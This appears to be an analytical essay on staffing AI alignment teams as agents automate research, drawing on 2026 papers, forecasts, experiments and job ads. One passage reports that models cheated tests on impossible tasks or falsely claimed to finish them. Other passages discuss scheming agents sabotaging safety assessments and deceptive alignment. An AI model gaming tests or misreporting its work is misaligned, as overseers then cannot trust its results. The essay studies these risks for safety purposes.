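Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. They reason that AI gets better at alignment research as it gets more dangerous, so it will be most productive when the need is greatest. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls this the "big" claim for automated alignment and argues that it mistakenly assumes progress is limited mainly by how capable AI is. According to the paper, the main obstacles are structural, and useful automation depends on building institutions that can carry it out.

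*Building AI research fleets* describes how assembly lines worked well only after factories had developed new methods of management, quality control and training. Similarly, trading firms had to set up systems for managing risk and complying with the law before they could succeed with automated trading. An alignment team would have to decide who chooses which AI findings are used to train the next model, how a reviewer traces a conclusion back to its data, and who can stop a project. Besides scientists, it would need research managers and engineers who build record-keeping systems.

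OpenAI's Superalignment team illustrates the argument. According to people familiar with its work, the company promised the team computing power and never delivered it. A more capable model wouldn't have secured that computing power. Finnveden likewise thought that an organisation would need a great deal of internal support, and perhaps advance commitments or regulation, to stop work on capabilities and concentrate on alignment. A sceptic in another online discussion doubted that companies would make such a switch, because a company willing to do so would presumably already be spending much more on alignment.

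Still, the capability of AI has clearly been a bottleneck too. No reorganisation could have made GPT-4 write almost all of a team's code, as Claude was doing for Leike's team by the end of 2025. Africa instead sees the main limit as people's judgement about which questions to ask and how to make them precise. In March 2026, he thought AI was unlikely to replace that judgement within 18 months. As AI improves, more of the remaining limits come from people and organisations.

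### If the window is 6 to 12 months

People who work on these plans take the forecast of a short critical period seriously, though it may be wrong. In *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, and Rob Wiblin discuss a 12-month window after AI takes over AI research and development. Cotra says that people would slow the work down by checking everything, but would give the AI systems the power to take over if they didn't. The solution is to develop methods that justify relying on the systems' output, and the people who develop them need to make most of their progress before the window begins.

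A company can't staff such a period after it has begun. Assume that it takes three months to recruit a researcher and six more before that person can supervise AI research well:

| Recruitment begins | Useful months in a 6-month window | Useful months in a 12-month window |
|---|---|---|
| A year before the window opens | 6 | 12 |
| Six months before | 3 | 9 |
| When it opens | 0 | 3 |

Nine months is a favourable assumption, because it applies to someone who is already a competent researcher. If becoming an expert takes four years of research, as in the earlier example, anyone who is an expert when the window opens will have started at least four years earlier. Late recruits would also need help from experienced colleagues when those colleagues had the least time to give it. At Finnveden's speed, AI researchers would do more than eleven years of work in the nine months before a new recruit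 was ready.

Nobody knows when the window will open, so the company has to employ these people for longer than the forecast requires. At $150 an hour, keeping 50 experienced researchers beyond its current needs would cost about $15 million a year, or $45 million if the window opened three years later than expected. In the meantime, they could do the research that Finnveden thought would determine how much AI can safely take over, and keep their own judgement in practice.

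The ICML paper's argument would change whom the company hires more than when it hires them. If institutions are the main obstacle, some of those 50 people should be managers and engineers who can design the review process and test it on today's agents, while mistakes still do little harm.

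## Which tasks people must keep, in two analyses from 2026

A company could have those 50 people in place before the window opens and still approve an unsafe system, because its experts might all share a mistaken belief. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that this could happen even if no AI system tried to sabotage the research. Two months earlier, David Africa, who worked at the same institute, had sorted alignment research by how soon AI could do it. He advised his colleagues to stop hiring and funding people mainly to run experiments. Both analyses describe work that people have to keep for now. Enough has happened since March to test some of Africa's forecasts. The staffing examples in this section are the author's own.

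### A safety assessment that nobody knows is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. The current agent and the people working with it study the next agent and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

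This plan fails if the first agent is already scheming and sabotages the work. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though in that case the company at least knows it has a problem. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside to focus on a convincing assessment that contains an error nobody has noticed.

The error may be in a single study, such as too strong a conclusion from a test on a weaker model. It may also arise from combining studies that are each sound. In the paper's example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

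As an invented example, suppose a scheming agent would get a reassuring result in any one paper one time in five. If the papers' errors were independent, it would get ten reassuring results about once in ten million times. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a wrong theory would make all ten papers reassuring whatever the agent was like, the scheming agent would get ten reassuring results about one time in 20. An eleventh paper based on the same theory wouldn't reduce that risk.

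Human scientists make this kind of mistake too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but a company that deploys an unsafe system may not get a second chance.

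### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect that people will catch fewer errors in AI research than in human research.

The first is training. If people reward an agent for research that looks right to them, the agent learns to avoid only the mistakes they notice. A reviewer with a good record on papers written by people may therefore do worse on papers written by AI.

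Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer may not think to look for this because a human researcher is unlikely to do it.

Some arguments for the safety of superintelligence may also rely on concepts people can't follow, so people would be unable to find the errors in them. Finally, copies of one model share weights and training data, so their mistakes are probably more alike than those of separate human teams. The volume of AI research makes this worse, because an assessment that draws on thousands of papers has many more hidden connections between them.

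The evidence for this is still indirect. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. These results show that current models produce misleading work, but the researchers knew the tasks were impossible, which made the deception easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues have no measurement of how many errors get past experts who don't know the answer, and one would be difficult to obtain.

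### From experimenters to something like a research funder

The work left to people changes as automation advances. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models. People set the targets, judge how far the results carry over to real use, and put together the safety assessment. They must know the experiments well enough to tell when an agent has raised a score without improving the behaviour the score was supposed to measure.

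Later, agents invent new lines of research and new ways to measure progress, and increasingly write the safety assessments too. People evaluate the results, set the general direction and divide up resources, much as a funding body does. A flaw in a measure that an agent invented would affect every later study that tried to score better on it, so people would have particular reason to examine new measures closely.

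But a funder can send a difficult proposal to outside scientists who do similar work themselves, and few such scientists would be left if the experts had stopped doing research.

### When a hundred reviewers are hardly better than ten

The review formula treats every reviewer as equally useful. That is roughly right if reviewers make unrelated mistakes, because one person often notices what another has missed, but it is badly wrong if they share a bias.

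In an invented example, a company has several people review each AI-produced report, and rejects the report if any of them recognises a serious flaw. People with the same background all overlook the same fifth of flaws, because of something they were all taught. Each of them recognises any other flaw half of the time, independently of the others. People from another background also overlook a fifth of flaws, but which ones has nothing to do with the first group's blind spot. With *k* backgrounds and *m* reviewers from each, the share of flaws that everybody misses is

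(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^*m*)^*k*

| Reviewers per report | All from one background | Split between two | Split among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |

One reviewer misses 60% of flaws, two from the same background together miss 40%, and four miss 25%. After the first ten, more reviewers from that background add almost nothing. Four reviewers from four different backgrounds miss 13%, a smaller share than a hundred reviewers from the same background would miss.

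Outsiders can be worth hiring even if they are worse at finding flaws than the specialists. If five of the ten reviewers are alignment researchers and the other five come from another field and each recognise a flaw outside their own blind spot only a quarter of the time, the group misses 9% of flaws, compared with 20% for ten alignment researchers.

Reviewers' real backgrounds overlap more than this, since people who work on AI safety read many of the same papers. If no human can see 5% of flaws, any mixture of reviewers will miss at least that 5%. A varied group will also raise more mistaken objections, which somebody has to settle. A company that dismisses an objection because only one reviewer in ten raised it loses most of the benefit of hiring that reviewer.

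The level of agreement among reviewers doesn't show whether they share a bias. The safety researchers in the *TASTE* study often disagreed, which suggests that their individual errors were large. A company can reduce such errors by adding reviewers. Planted flaws, which Leike also proposed, can expose a mistake that reviewers share. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. A company could try this with reviewers from different fields to learn which of them find flaws the others miss, and hire accordingly.

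Two of the paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, have since helped to found Resolution, a non-profit research organisation whose structure reflects a similar idea. It aims to have 40–80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. It plans to give a handful of research directors substantial freedom over their direction, culture and hiring, so that different approaches to alignment survive within one organisation. Its founders think safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

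### Remedies that still need people

Bowkis and colleagues consider two main ways to make agents reliable at research people can't check well. One is to train the agents on related tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. This training will be flawed if the existing tests measure honesty badly. People also can't confirm directly that the skill has carried over, because they can't judge the harder task well. They would need a theory of when such skills carry over, and nobody has a reliable one yet.

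The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim, and a person has to judge only the smaller question that decides the dispute. But some of these smaller questions are still matters of judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weaker model apply to the next agent. Current methods assume that one person can answer each question correctly and that the answers are easy to combine. The first assumption fails if experts disagree, and the second fails if the answers depend on one another.

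Companies can also try to improve human judgement directly, by selecting and training reviewers more carefully or having agents point out the important decisions in their own work. They could also use the Delphi method, in which experts give separate opinions and revise them after seeing the others'. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to fall short because human judgement has limits, but a company can start on them with its present staff, without waiting for a new theory.

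One of their more speculative ideas could greatly reduce the review load. Agents would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a separate agent would test whether it could predict the original conclusions from the condensed version. Suppose a company condenses 2,000 reports into 20 studies. If five people from different fields each spent 12 hours on every study, the review would take 1,200 hours a year, the capacity of one full-time reviewer. Inspecting a quarter of the original reports once would take five full-time reviewers. However, if most of the 2,000 reports shared an error, a good condensed version would contain it too.

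### Africa's four kinds of work

Bowkis and colleagues don't say when AI might take over each kind of research. David Africa tried to in a note on his personal website dated 14 March 2026. He refers to evidence "from AISI internally", and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave his affiliation as UK AISI that summer. He has since moved to Resolution, according to *David Demitri Africa*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

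The note discusses what "our team" should do, but it is personal and doesn't state the institute's policy. Much of its evidence is brief reports of what people at AI companies and other organisations think, which readers can't check. Africa also commented on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues before it was published, so agreement between the two analyses should count for less than agreement between independent ones.

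He expects AI to automate a task sooner if the task is well specified, its results are easy to verify and feedback comes quickly. It also helps if there are many examples to train on and if the task doesn't draw on several fields. These properties tend to occur together, and he uses them to divide research into four categories.

| Category | Example from alignment | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
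| A. Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation of most tasks within 6–12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for a known behaviour, such as sycophancy | Continued progress, with week-long experimental work possibly automated by mid-2027 |
| C. Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold gain from AI as a brainstorming partner, and no leap within 18 months |
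| D. Strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to be automated, with little change within 18 months |

The boundary between B and C matters most for his argument. In B, people already know roughly what they want to find out, while in C they have a worry they haven't yet turned into a question anyone can investigate. Many researchers worry, for example, about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. To test for it, somebody has to decide what would count as the model having that goal, and a test built on the wrong definition could give precise but useless results. AI can propose 20 definitions, but Africa thinks people still have to recognise which one captures the original worry. He writes that three of five research agendas hadn't found the right precise questions.

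He doesn't expect B to be easy either. Google DeepMind's research on debate progressed slowly despite a strong team and access to automation. One unexpected problem was that the AI jurors' verdicts were too closely correlated, which also worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### Fewer people to run experiments

Africa advises against hiring or funding people mainly for specified execution. He would instead look for people who can build tools that take advantage of automation, or who are unusually good at getting work out of Claude. He also mentions people with management experience, because someone has to organise the work. He wants his own team to concentrate on formalisation and strategy, and grant-makers to fund open-ended technical work and formalisation. He also thinks, with low confidence, that the field should hire many people with research taste.

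To see what this means for headcount, suppose a team of ten spends 40% of its time on specified execution, 30% on open-ended technical work, 20% on formalisation and 10% on strategy. AI then cuts the human time for execution by 90%, including checking. It halves the time for open-ended work and, in line with Africa's estimate, for formalisation. Strategy takes as long as before. Work that used to take 100 human hours now takes 39:

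4 + 15 + 10 + 10 = 39

If the organisation wants twice as much research as before, it needs 7.8 people instead of ten. Formalisation and strategy need four of them, up from three, while execution and open-ended work need 3.8, down from seven. The organisation could therefore cut its staff by a fifth and still have to recruit another person for formalisation and strategy, the work that Africa thinks the fewest people can do.

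### What a time horizon reveals about staffing

Africa based his dates partly on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. He started from a horizon of 14.5 hours, which he suspected was too high. Six days after his note, METR (2026) discussed the uncertainty in its estimates, including a recent correction that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. His middle scenario assumed that the horizon would double every 129 days, close to the doubling time of 131 days since 2023 that METR (2026) had estimated in January.

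For October 2026, his slow, middle and fast scenarios gave horizons of 1.25, two and four days. He must have meant 24-hour days, since 14.5 hours is already almost two working days. The horizons are therefore about 30, 48 and 96 hours of human work.

METR published its next major update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from METR's evaluations of public models, and the rest of its title says that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best of these models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At 40 hours, that falls between Africa's slow and middle scenarios. METR had added longer tasks to its tests in the meantime, so the comparison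 is rough, but this part of his forecast held up well.

The units could still mislead a manager. In his middle scenario, Africa expected tasks of about a week to become feasible by mid-2027, but his week is 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. Anyone who read this as an ordinary working week would have expected agents to reach that point more than half a year later than they did.

A horizon is most useful for staffing when people can easily check the result. Suppose a project has ten steps that would each take a person 40 hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing any one of them. It would finish the whole project without help about once in a thousand tries. If a person spends two hours checking each attempt and has the agent repeat the failures, the project takes an average of 20 attempts and 40 hours of human time, instead of 400. This assumes that each retry is as likely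 to succeed as the first attempt, and that the person can recognise failure in two hours.

In formalisation or strategy, the person often can't tell which outputs are right. Ten definitions of deceptive alignment with a 50% success rate are of little use to someone who doesn't know which five are correct. Naam adds that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a machine has to be able to score them. A longer horizon is therefore a good reason to hire fewer people for category A, but it is little guide to how many a team needs for C and D.

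### Mathematics moved faster than he expected

Africa thought automation of well-defined mathematical work might lag 6 to 12 months behind automation of experimental machine learning. He inferred this partly from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems published by Epoch AI. The best model scored 37.5% on its hardest level, Tier 4. He concluded that funders of theoretical research should expect to need human researchers for longer.

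QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI replaced the original Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 problems in June, but a rise from about a third to nearly all in six months is too large to explain mainly by the corrections. The forecast that mathematics would lag is now considerably weaker, at least for problems somebody has already stated clearly.

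Stating them takes a different skill. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and Africa would put much of that work in category C. A theory team may now need fewer people to work through proofs, but the FrontierMath result is not evidence that it needs fewer people to choose what to prove.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

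Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no score. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a particular kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for.

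Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional money for processors. The agents did all the engineering, with human help on only one software bug. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Eleven of the researchers' collaborators had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

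Both papers scored poorly, with the one on personas receiving 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave them up too soon and settled for less interesting claims. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

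This strongly supports Africa's forecast about execution, although his deadline doesn't pass until March 2027 and OpenAI's agents still fail at many routine tasks. It also fits his view that judgement would take longer. He had used the meaning of "persona" as an example of formalisation in his note. However, Africa was one of the two graders, so he was in effect judging a test of his own forecast, and both graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The sample was only two papers, and some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

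The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, in case the first set-up had held the agents back. The new agent found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

### An hour at the right moment

AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same flaws. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. The reviews listed fatal objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them about equal weight. An experienced supervisor could have told them which objection to take seriously.

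The experiment didn't test how much such a supervisor would have helped, because the agents were supposed to work alone. Someone who looked at the persona project on its first day might have noticed that the agent had dropped its other ideas after testing only one. An hour of advice then could have helped more than many hours of review at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues say that the grading took days of work from experts on the exact question, which was one reason they could study only two papers. If a proper inspection takes two working days instead of 12 hours, the company that inspected 500 reports a year needs almost seven full-time reviewers instead of five.

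A company may also struggle to find people as well qualified as these graders, who had spent months on the same questions. They recognised the agents' mistakes easily, which is encouraging, but a company that uses agents to investigate something new won't have anyone who has already done the study. The undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues are more likely in that situation, and this experiment couldn't have revealed them.

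### Open-ended work divides in two

The evidence on category B is mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. Africa had listed designing a new evaluation for a specific behaviour as an ordinary example of category B, so his hope that AI might take over such work by mid-2027 looks weaker.

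Yet agents at Anthropic invented effective training methods in August, which also seems to belong in B. Those agents, though, had a score to improve. Africa included ease of verification among his five properties, but his category B combines work that has a score with work that doesn't. Splitting the category would be better for staffing, because a team can already hand over much of the work that has a score, while the rest still needs experienced people.

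### What will not be clear until late 2027

Africa's forecasts for formalisation and strategic judgement run until September 2027, so it's too soon to say whether they were right. The early signs are in his favour. Newsroom America reports that in another of METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs at Anthropic that AI working on its own will soon contribute more.

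His estimate of a twofold gain in formalisation is also hard to test, because nobody appears to have measured it and he knew of no good benchmark for the skill. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a researcher whose group studies the basic concepts behind agency and trust writes that the group is joining Resolution partly to use AI to speed up its work, but that it isn't clear how much this will help.

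The August result at Anthropic, where complete human ideas didn't help the agents, counts against Africa's claim that good direction becomes more valuable as execution gets easier, at least for well-studied problems whose results can be scored. Resolution is relying on the claim being true for other problems. It wants to organise its work around people's research taste and hire experienced researchers, and it doesn't currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring. Africa now works there, so these plans show that he and his colleagues take the idea seriously, but they aren't independent support for it.

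Africa describes two ways he could be wrong. Taste might turn out to be mostly reasoning and search, which AI could acquire quite suddenly. A new way to check claims about alignment could also turn much of formalisation into ordinary technical work. If either happened, an organisation that had hired many senior researchers would have overspent on salaries. One that had decided against hiring them, and found that AI still lacked taste, would have nobody to choose its research or judge the results, and that mistake would take much longer to correct.

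The advice also depends on whether enough such people are available. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, but $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may make the shortage worse for others.

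## What safety teams are hiring for

Africa's advice to hire people for their research taste, and not mainly to run experiments, is one researcher's opinion. MATS, the training programme that published his profile, has twice asked employers and funders what they need. Both times, most technical teams wanted people to run experiments, although by the end of 2025 many expected AI to take over much of that work. Job advertisements from 2026 give some idea of whether hiring has changed since. The calculations in this section are the author's own.

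### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for the programme, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. Their report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), sorts safety staff into three types:

- Iterators run experiments in quick succession, usually on an agenda that somebody else has set, and use each result to decide what to try next.
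- Connectors create new research agendas by linking theory with experimental work.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves, but are most useful as managers and communicators.

The report's main example of an Iterator is Ethan Perez, and its examples of Connectors include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. The types are loose, and people become harder to classify as they gain experience. An experienced Iterator has the research taste to predict how an experiment will turn out and choose the next one without much discussion. Demand for Iterators therefore differs from demand for people who only do what Africa calls specified execution.

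Different kinds of organisation wanted different people:

| Who was hiring or funding | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTE staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 FTE staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

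The companies hoped experienced Iterators would help with a large backlog of experiments and with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also wanted very strong programmers, because weaker ones can get lost in a huge company codebase. Academics wanted Iterators too, but valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did.

Most small organisations start with one Connector, who hires people to pursue his or her ideas. A second Connector would probably want to pursue different ideas. One interviewee said a newcomer's ideas would have to be really good, because there were already plenty of "idea guys" without good ideas. At around 20 staff, these organisations began to need Amplifiers to manage people and projects.

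One of the report's contributors wrote in the online discussion that many interviewees said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The contributor agreed that the report had left out what new organisations would need. So the results are better evidence of who could get a job in 2024 than of who was missing from the field as a whole.

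A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, also objected that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. The contributor replied that one manager lets a team hire five to ten more Iterators. So managers may be very important even if a team needs few of them.

### A shortage of supervisors

For the second study, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. The study also covers some policy jobs, so it isn't a repeat of the first survey with the same questions and the same kinds of people.

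Its main finding is that safety organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Many talented junior researchers are entering the field, but each senior researcher can guide only a few before quality suffers. As a result, even organisations with money to spend turn good candidates away. They tend to hire people who can set their own direction and be useful at once, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. At some larger organisations, internal limits on headcount instead kept teams from hiring people they had time to supervise.

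Agents may worsen this shortage, because supervising them takes some of the same people's time. In the earlier example of a company with 40 experts, 48 people had to be in training at any time to replace the experts who left. If each trainee needs five hours of supervision a week, each expert has to spend six hours a week on it. Suppose each expert has eight hours a week for supervision and starts to spend four of them directing agents and checking the results. The experts can then support only 32 trainees, a third fewer than the company needs. The company might not notice for years, since its output would probably rise.

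Agents could also ease the shortage if they save the experts enough time on their own experiments that the experts can train more people. But a company would have to choose to use that time for training, even though spending it on agents would produce results sooner.

### Why the tools favour experienced engineers

The second study describes an "automation paradox" in which AI makes it easier to write code, yet employers ask more of the people they hire. Interviewees said senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones did. Senior engineers recognise a poor design and have the AI correct it, while junior engineers often accept what it produces and build programs that someone later has to rewrite.

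In an invented example, an agent writes small programs for a research team. A senior engineer spends 30 minutes checking and improving each one. A junior engineer accepts each one after a five-minute glance, which looks six times faster at first, but one in four of the programs accepted this way has a design flaw that takes ten hours to fix. On average, the junior engineer's programs take 155 minutes of human time, about five times as much as the senior engineer's.

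This is another form of the difficulty with *c*, the checking time in the output formula. A manager who measures checking time could conclude that inexperienced reviewers are more efficient. The study relies only on what interviewees said about their teams, and it concerns engineering. Research may differ, though a badly chosen measure in an experiment seems at least as hard for a beginner to recognise as badly organised code.

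The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical execution. They also expected more demand for people with research taste and strategic judgement, and for people who can coordinate AI systems.

### Hiring Iterators anyway

In late 2025, technical teams still strongly preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the day-to-day experimental work. In the 2024 interviews, predictions about future needs had shown no consistent pattern.

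Hiring people for work that AI will soon take over can still make sense. yams and colleagues wrote that an Iterator recruited from outside AI safety may need six months or more to learn the field. If recruiting takes three months, learning the field takes six, and AI takes over the work two years after the search begins, the team gets 15 months of useful research. Those months may be worth paying for, because there is a long backlog of experiments and possibly little time before AI becomes much more capable.

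A better reason is that Iterators can learn to do more than run experiments. The 2024 report recommended that the programme favour them partly because, with enough experience, they often do well in jobs that seem to suit Connectors. Iterators are also much easier to find and train. The best preparation for thinking about AI safety is long practice at it, so an organisation can hardly recruit a Connector from another field. Recognising a good Connector usually takes several experts and weeks of conversation. Inexperienced Connectors tend to contribute little, and more of them were applying to training programmes than employers wanted. A team that stopped hiring Iterators in 2025 and looked for Connectors instead would have risked hiring people who liked big ideas but had no record of producing good ones.

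This reason for hiring Iterators is weaker if they stop learning. They have traditionally developed taste by working through many experiments and discussing them with other researchers. With agents, a new Iterator may see ten times as many results in a year but makes fewer of the small decisions behind each one. Nobody knows whether taste develops faster or more slowly this way, so a team that hires Iterators in the hope that they will become research leaders is taking a risk.

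OpenAI's figures and Kirgis and colleagues' experiment also suggest that agents still need people who understand experiments. An Iterator whose coding no longer justifies a salary may still be worth hiring to tell agents what to repeat.

### More valuable, but not necessarily more numerous

The expected shift towards Connectors doesn't tell us how many of them the field will need. Take the interviewees' wish for 50 Iterators and 10 Amplifiers, with two Connectors, and suppose that AI makes each Iterator five times as productive:

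| Situation | Iterators | Amplifiers | Connectors | Connectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 10 | 2 | 3% |
| With AI, same amount of research | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14% |
| With AI, five times as much research | 50 | 10 | 10 | 14% |

In the second row, Connectors become a much larger share of the staff, although the organisation has hired no more of them. In the third, the organisation needs eight more Connectors, on the assumption that five times as many experiments need five times as many research agendas. In either case, an employer could truthfully say that Connectors had become more important.

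The third row would also be hard to achieve if Soares is right that the efforts of several research leaders don't combine. Ten Connectors in one organisation may each pursue a different direction with five Iterators, and some of those directions would probably be poor.

A reader of the second study asked whether anyone had checked how well the first had held up, and worried that jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might not appear. The reply was that nobody had checked formally, and that the three types still seemed useful, but that AI companies were increasingly looking for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste". This would mean that companies now expect more from people in the same job, which is different from hiring more Connectors.

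Few people may fit what safety teams want. Some growing organisations told yams and colleagues that candidates with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they chose people who could cooperate and relied on existing leaders for the vision. If agents do the work of a large team, a researcher with good ideas and poor social skills might need fewer colleagues and so become easier to employ, but would still have to persuade a company to act on the results.

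### Coding agents in every engineering interview

Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, has a team that works on severe risks from future AI systems. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team would rather hire excellent people and adapt the team to them than look for one type of person. New staff all have much the same role, "member of technical staff", though some lean towards engineering and others towards science.

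The call lists three qualities. Candidates should share the team's view that human-level AI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. They should be self-starters who can make good choices under uncertainty and get things done quickly. They should also work well in a team. Some jobs don't require research experience, but every researcher has to be a fairly skilled engineer.

However, Farquhar and Shah now mostly care how productive a candidate will be with strong coding agents. Candidates may use agents without limit in all engineering interviews, and the team expects most people who choose not to use them to fail. Such an interview can test whether someone gives an agent clear instructions and notices when its code is wrong, two skills that the second study found distinguish senior engineers from junior ones.

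It also solves a problem with older ways of judging candidates. In 2024, yams and colleagues suggested that, of two otherwise similar researchers, the better Iterator was the one who had more good papers or code contributions, or who finished a programming test sooner. A candidate can now use an agent to do better on all of these measures. They may still show who works hard, but they are a poor guide to who can supervise AI.

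A candidate first sends a CV and a short note, which a person reads. The team then holds a brief screening interview. A fairly small number of candidates go on to about four longer interviews, and the few who remain have further conversations to match them with a group. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. UK AISI's *Careers* page describes a similar number of steps for technical jobs, with one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews.

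DeepMind's estimate covers only the time until interviews end. A successful candidate may then have to leave another job or move to a different country, so the three months allowed for recruitment in the earlier example of a critical window were optimistic.

### Shared beliefs and shared mistakes

DeepMind reasonably wants colleagues who take severe risks seriously, because someone who thinks the concern is mistaken is unlikely to look hard for signs of those risks. The team does not require people to agree on everything, since Farquhar and Shah say there is significant disagreement about the details and the best plan.

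But these people may share blind spots, which is a problem if they also review AI-produced research. Employers make this worse by relying on trusted colleagues to find candidates, because people mostly know others who have worked on similar things. A company could avoid some of the problem by making research and review separate jobs and looking elsewhere for reviewers.

OpenAI's listing for a *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, online in early September 2026, requires no experience in safety or alignment and is open to people who only recently decided that the subject matters. But the job is to make AI agents behave safely, so it would bring people from new backgrounds into research and not necessarily into review.

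### What the 2026 advertisements mention

Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI describe similar work in quite different terms in their job advertisements. All three seek people who can build and run experiments, and their advertisements differ most on AI agents.

The March 2026 version of Anthropic's job ad *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists automated alignment research among the team's topics. But it requires significant engineering experience, some experience with experimental AI research and some familiarity with safety, which would have suited an Iterator in 2024. Applicants don't have to show that they can direct agents or choose research questions. A version dated 30 June, titled *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), has the same requirements.

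The advertisement can't be a full description of the job, since Leike's team already relied on Claude for its code. On the application form, the company does say it wants people who "collaborate thoughtfully with Claude". Most likely it has kept older text in the advertisement and tests for newer skills in interviews. If so, the advertisement is weak evidence about whom it hires.

OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science*, from June 2026, puts more weight on judgement. It asks for "quantitative taste" and for people who can turn ambiguous questions into measurable experiments, which is close to what Africa calls formalisation. The work includes designing evaluations for failures such as hallucination and scheming. Applicants must be able to work without close daily guidance, as one would expect if supervisors are scarce. The advertisement doesn't ask for experience with agents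 either.

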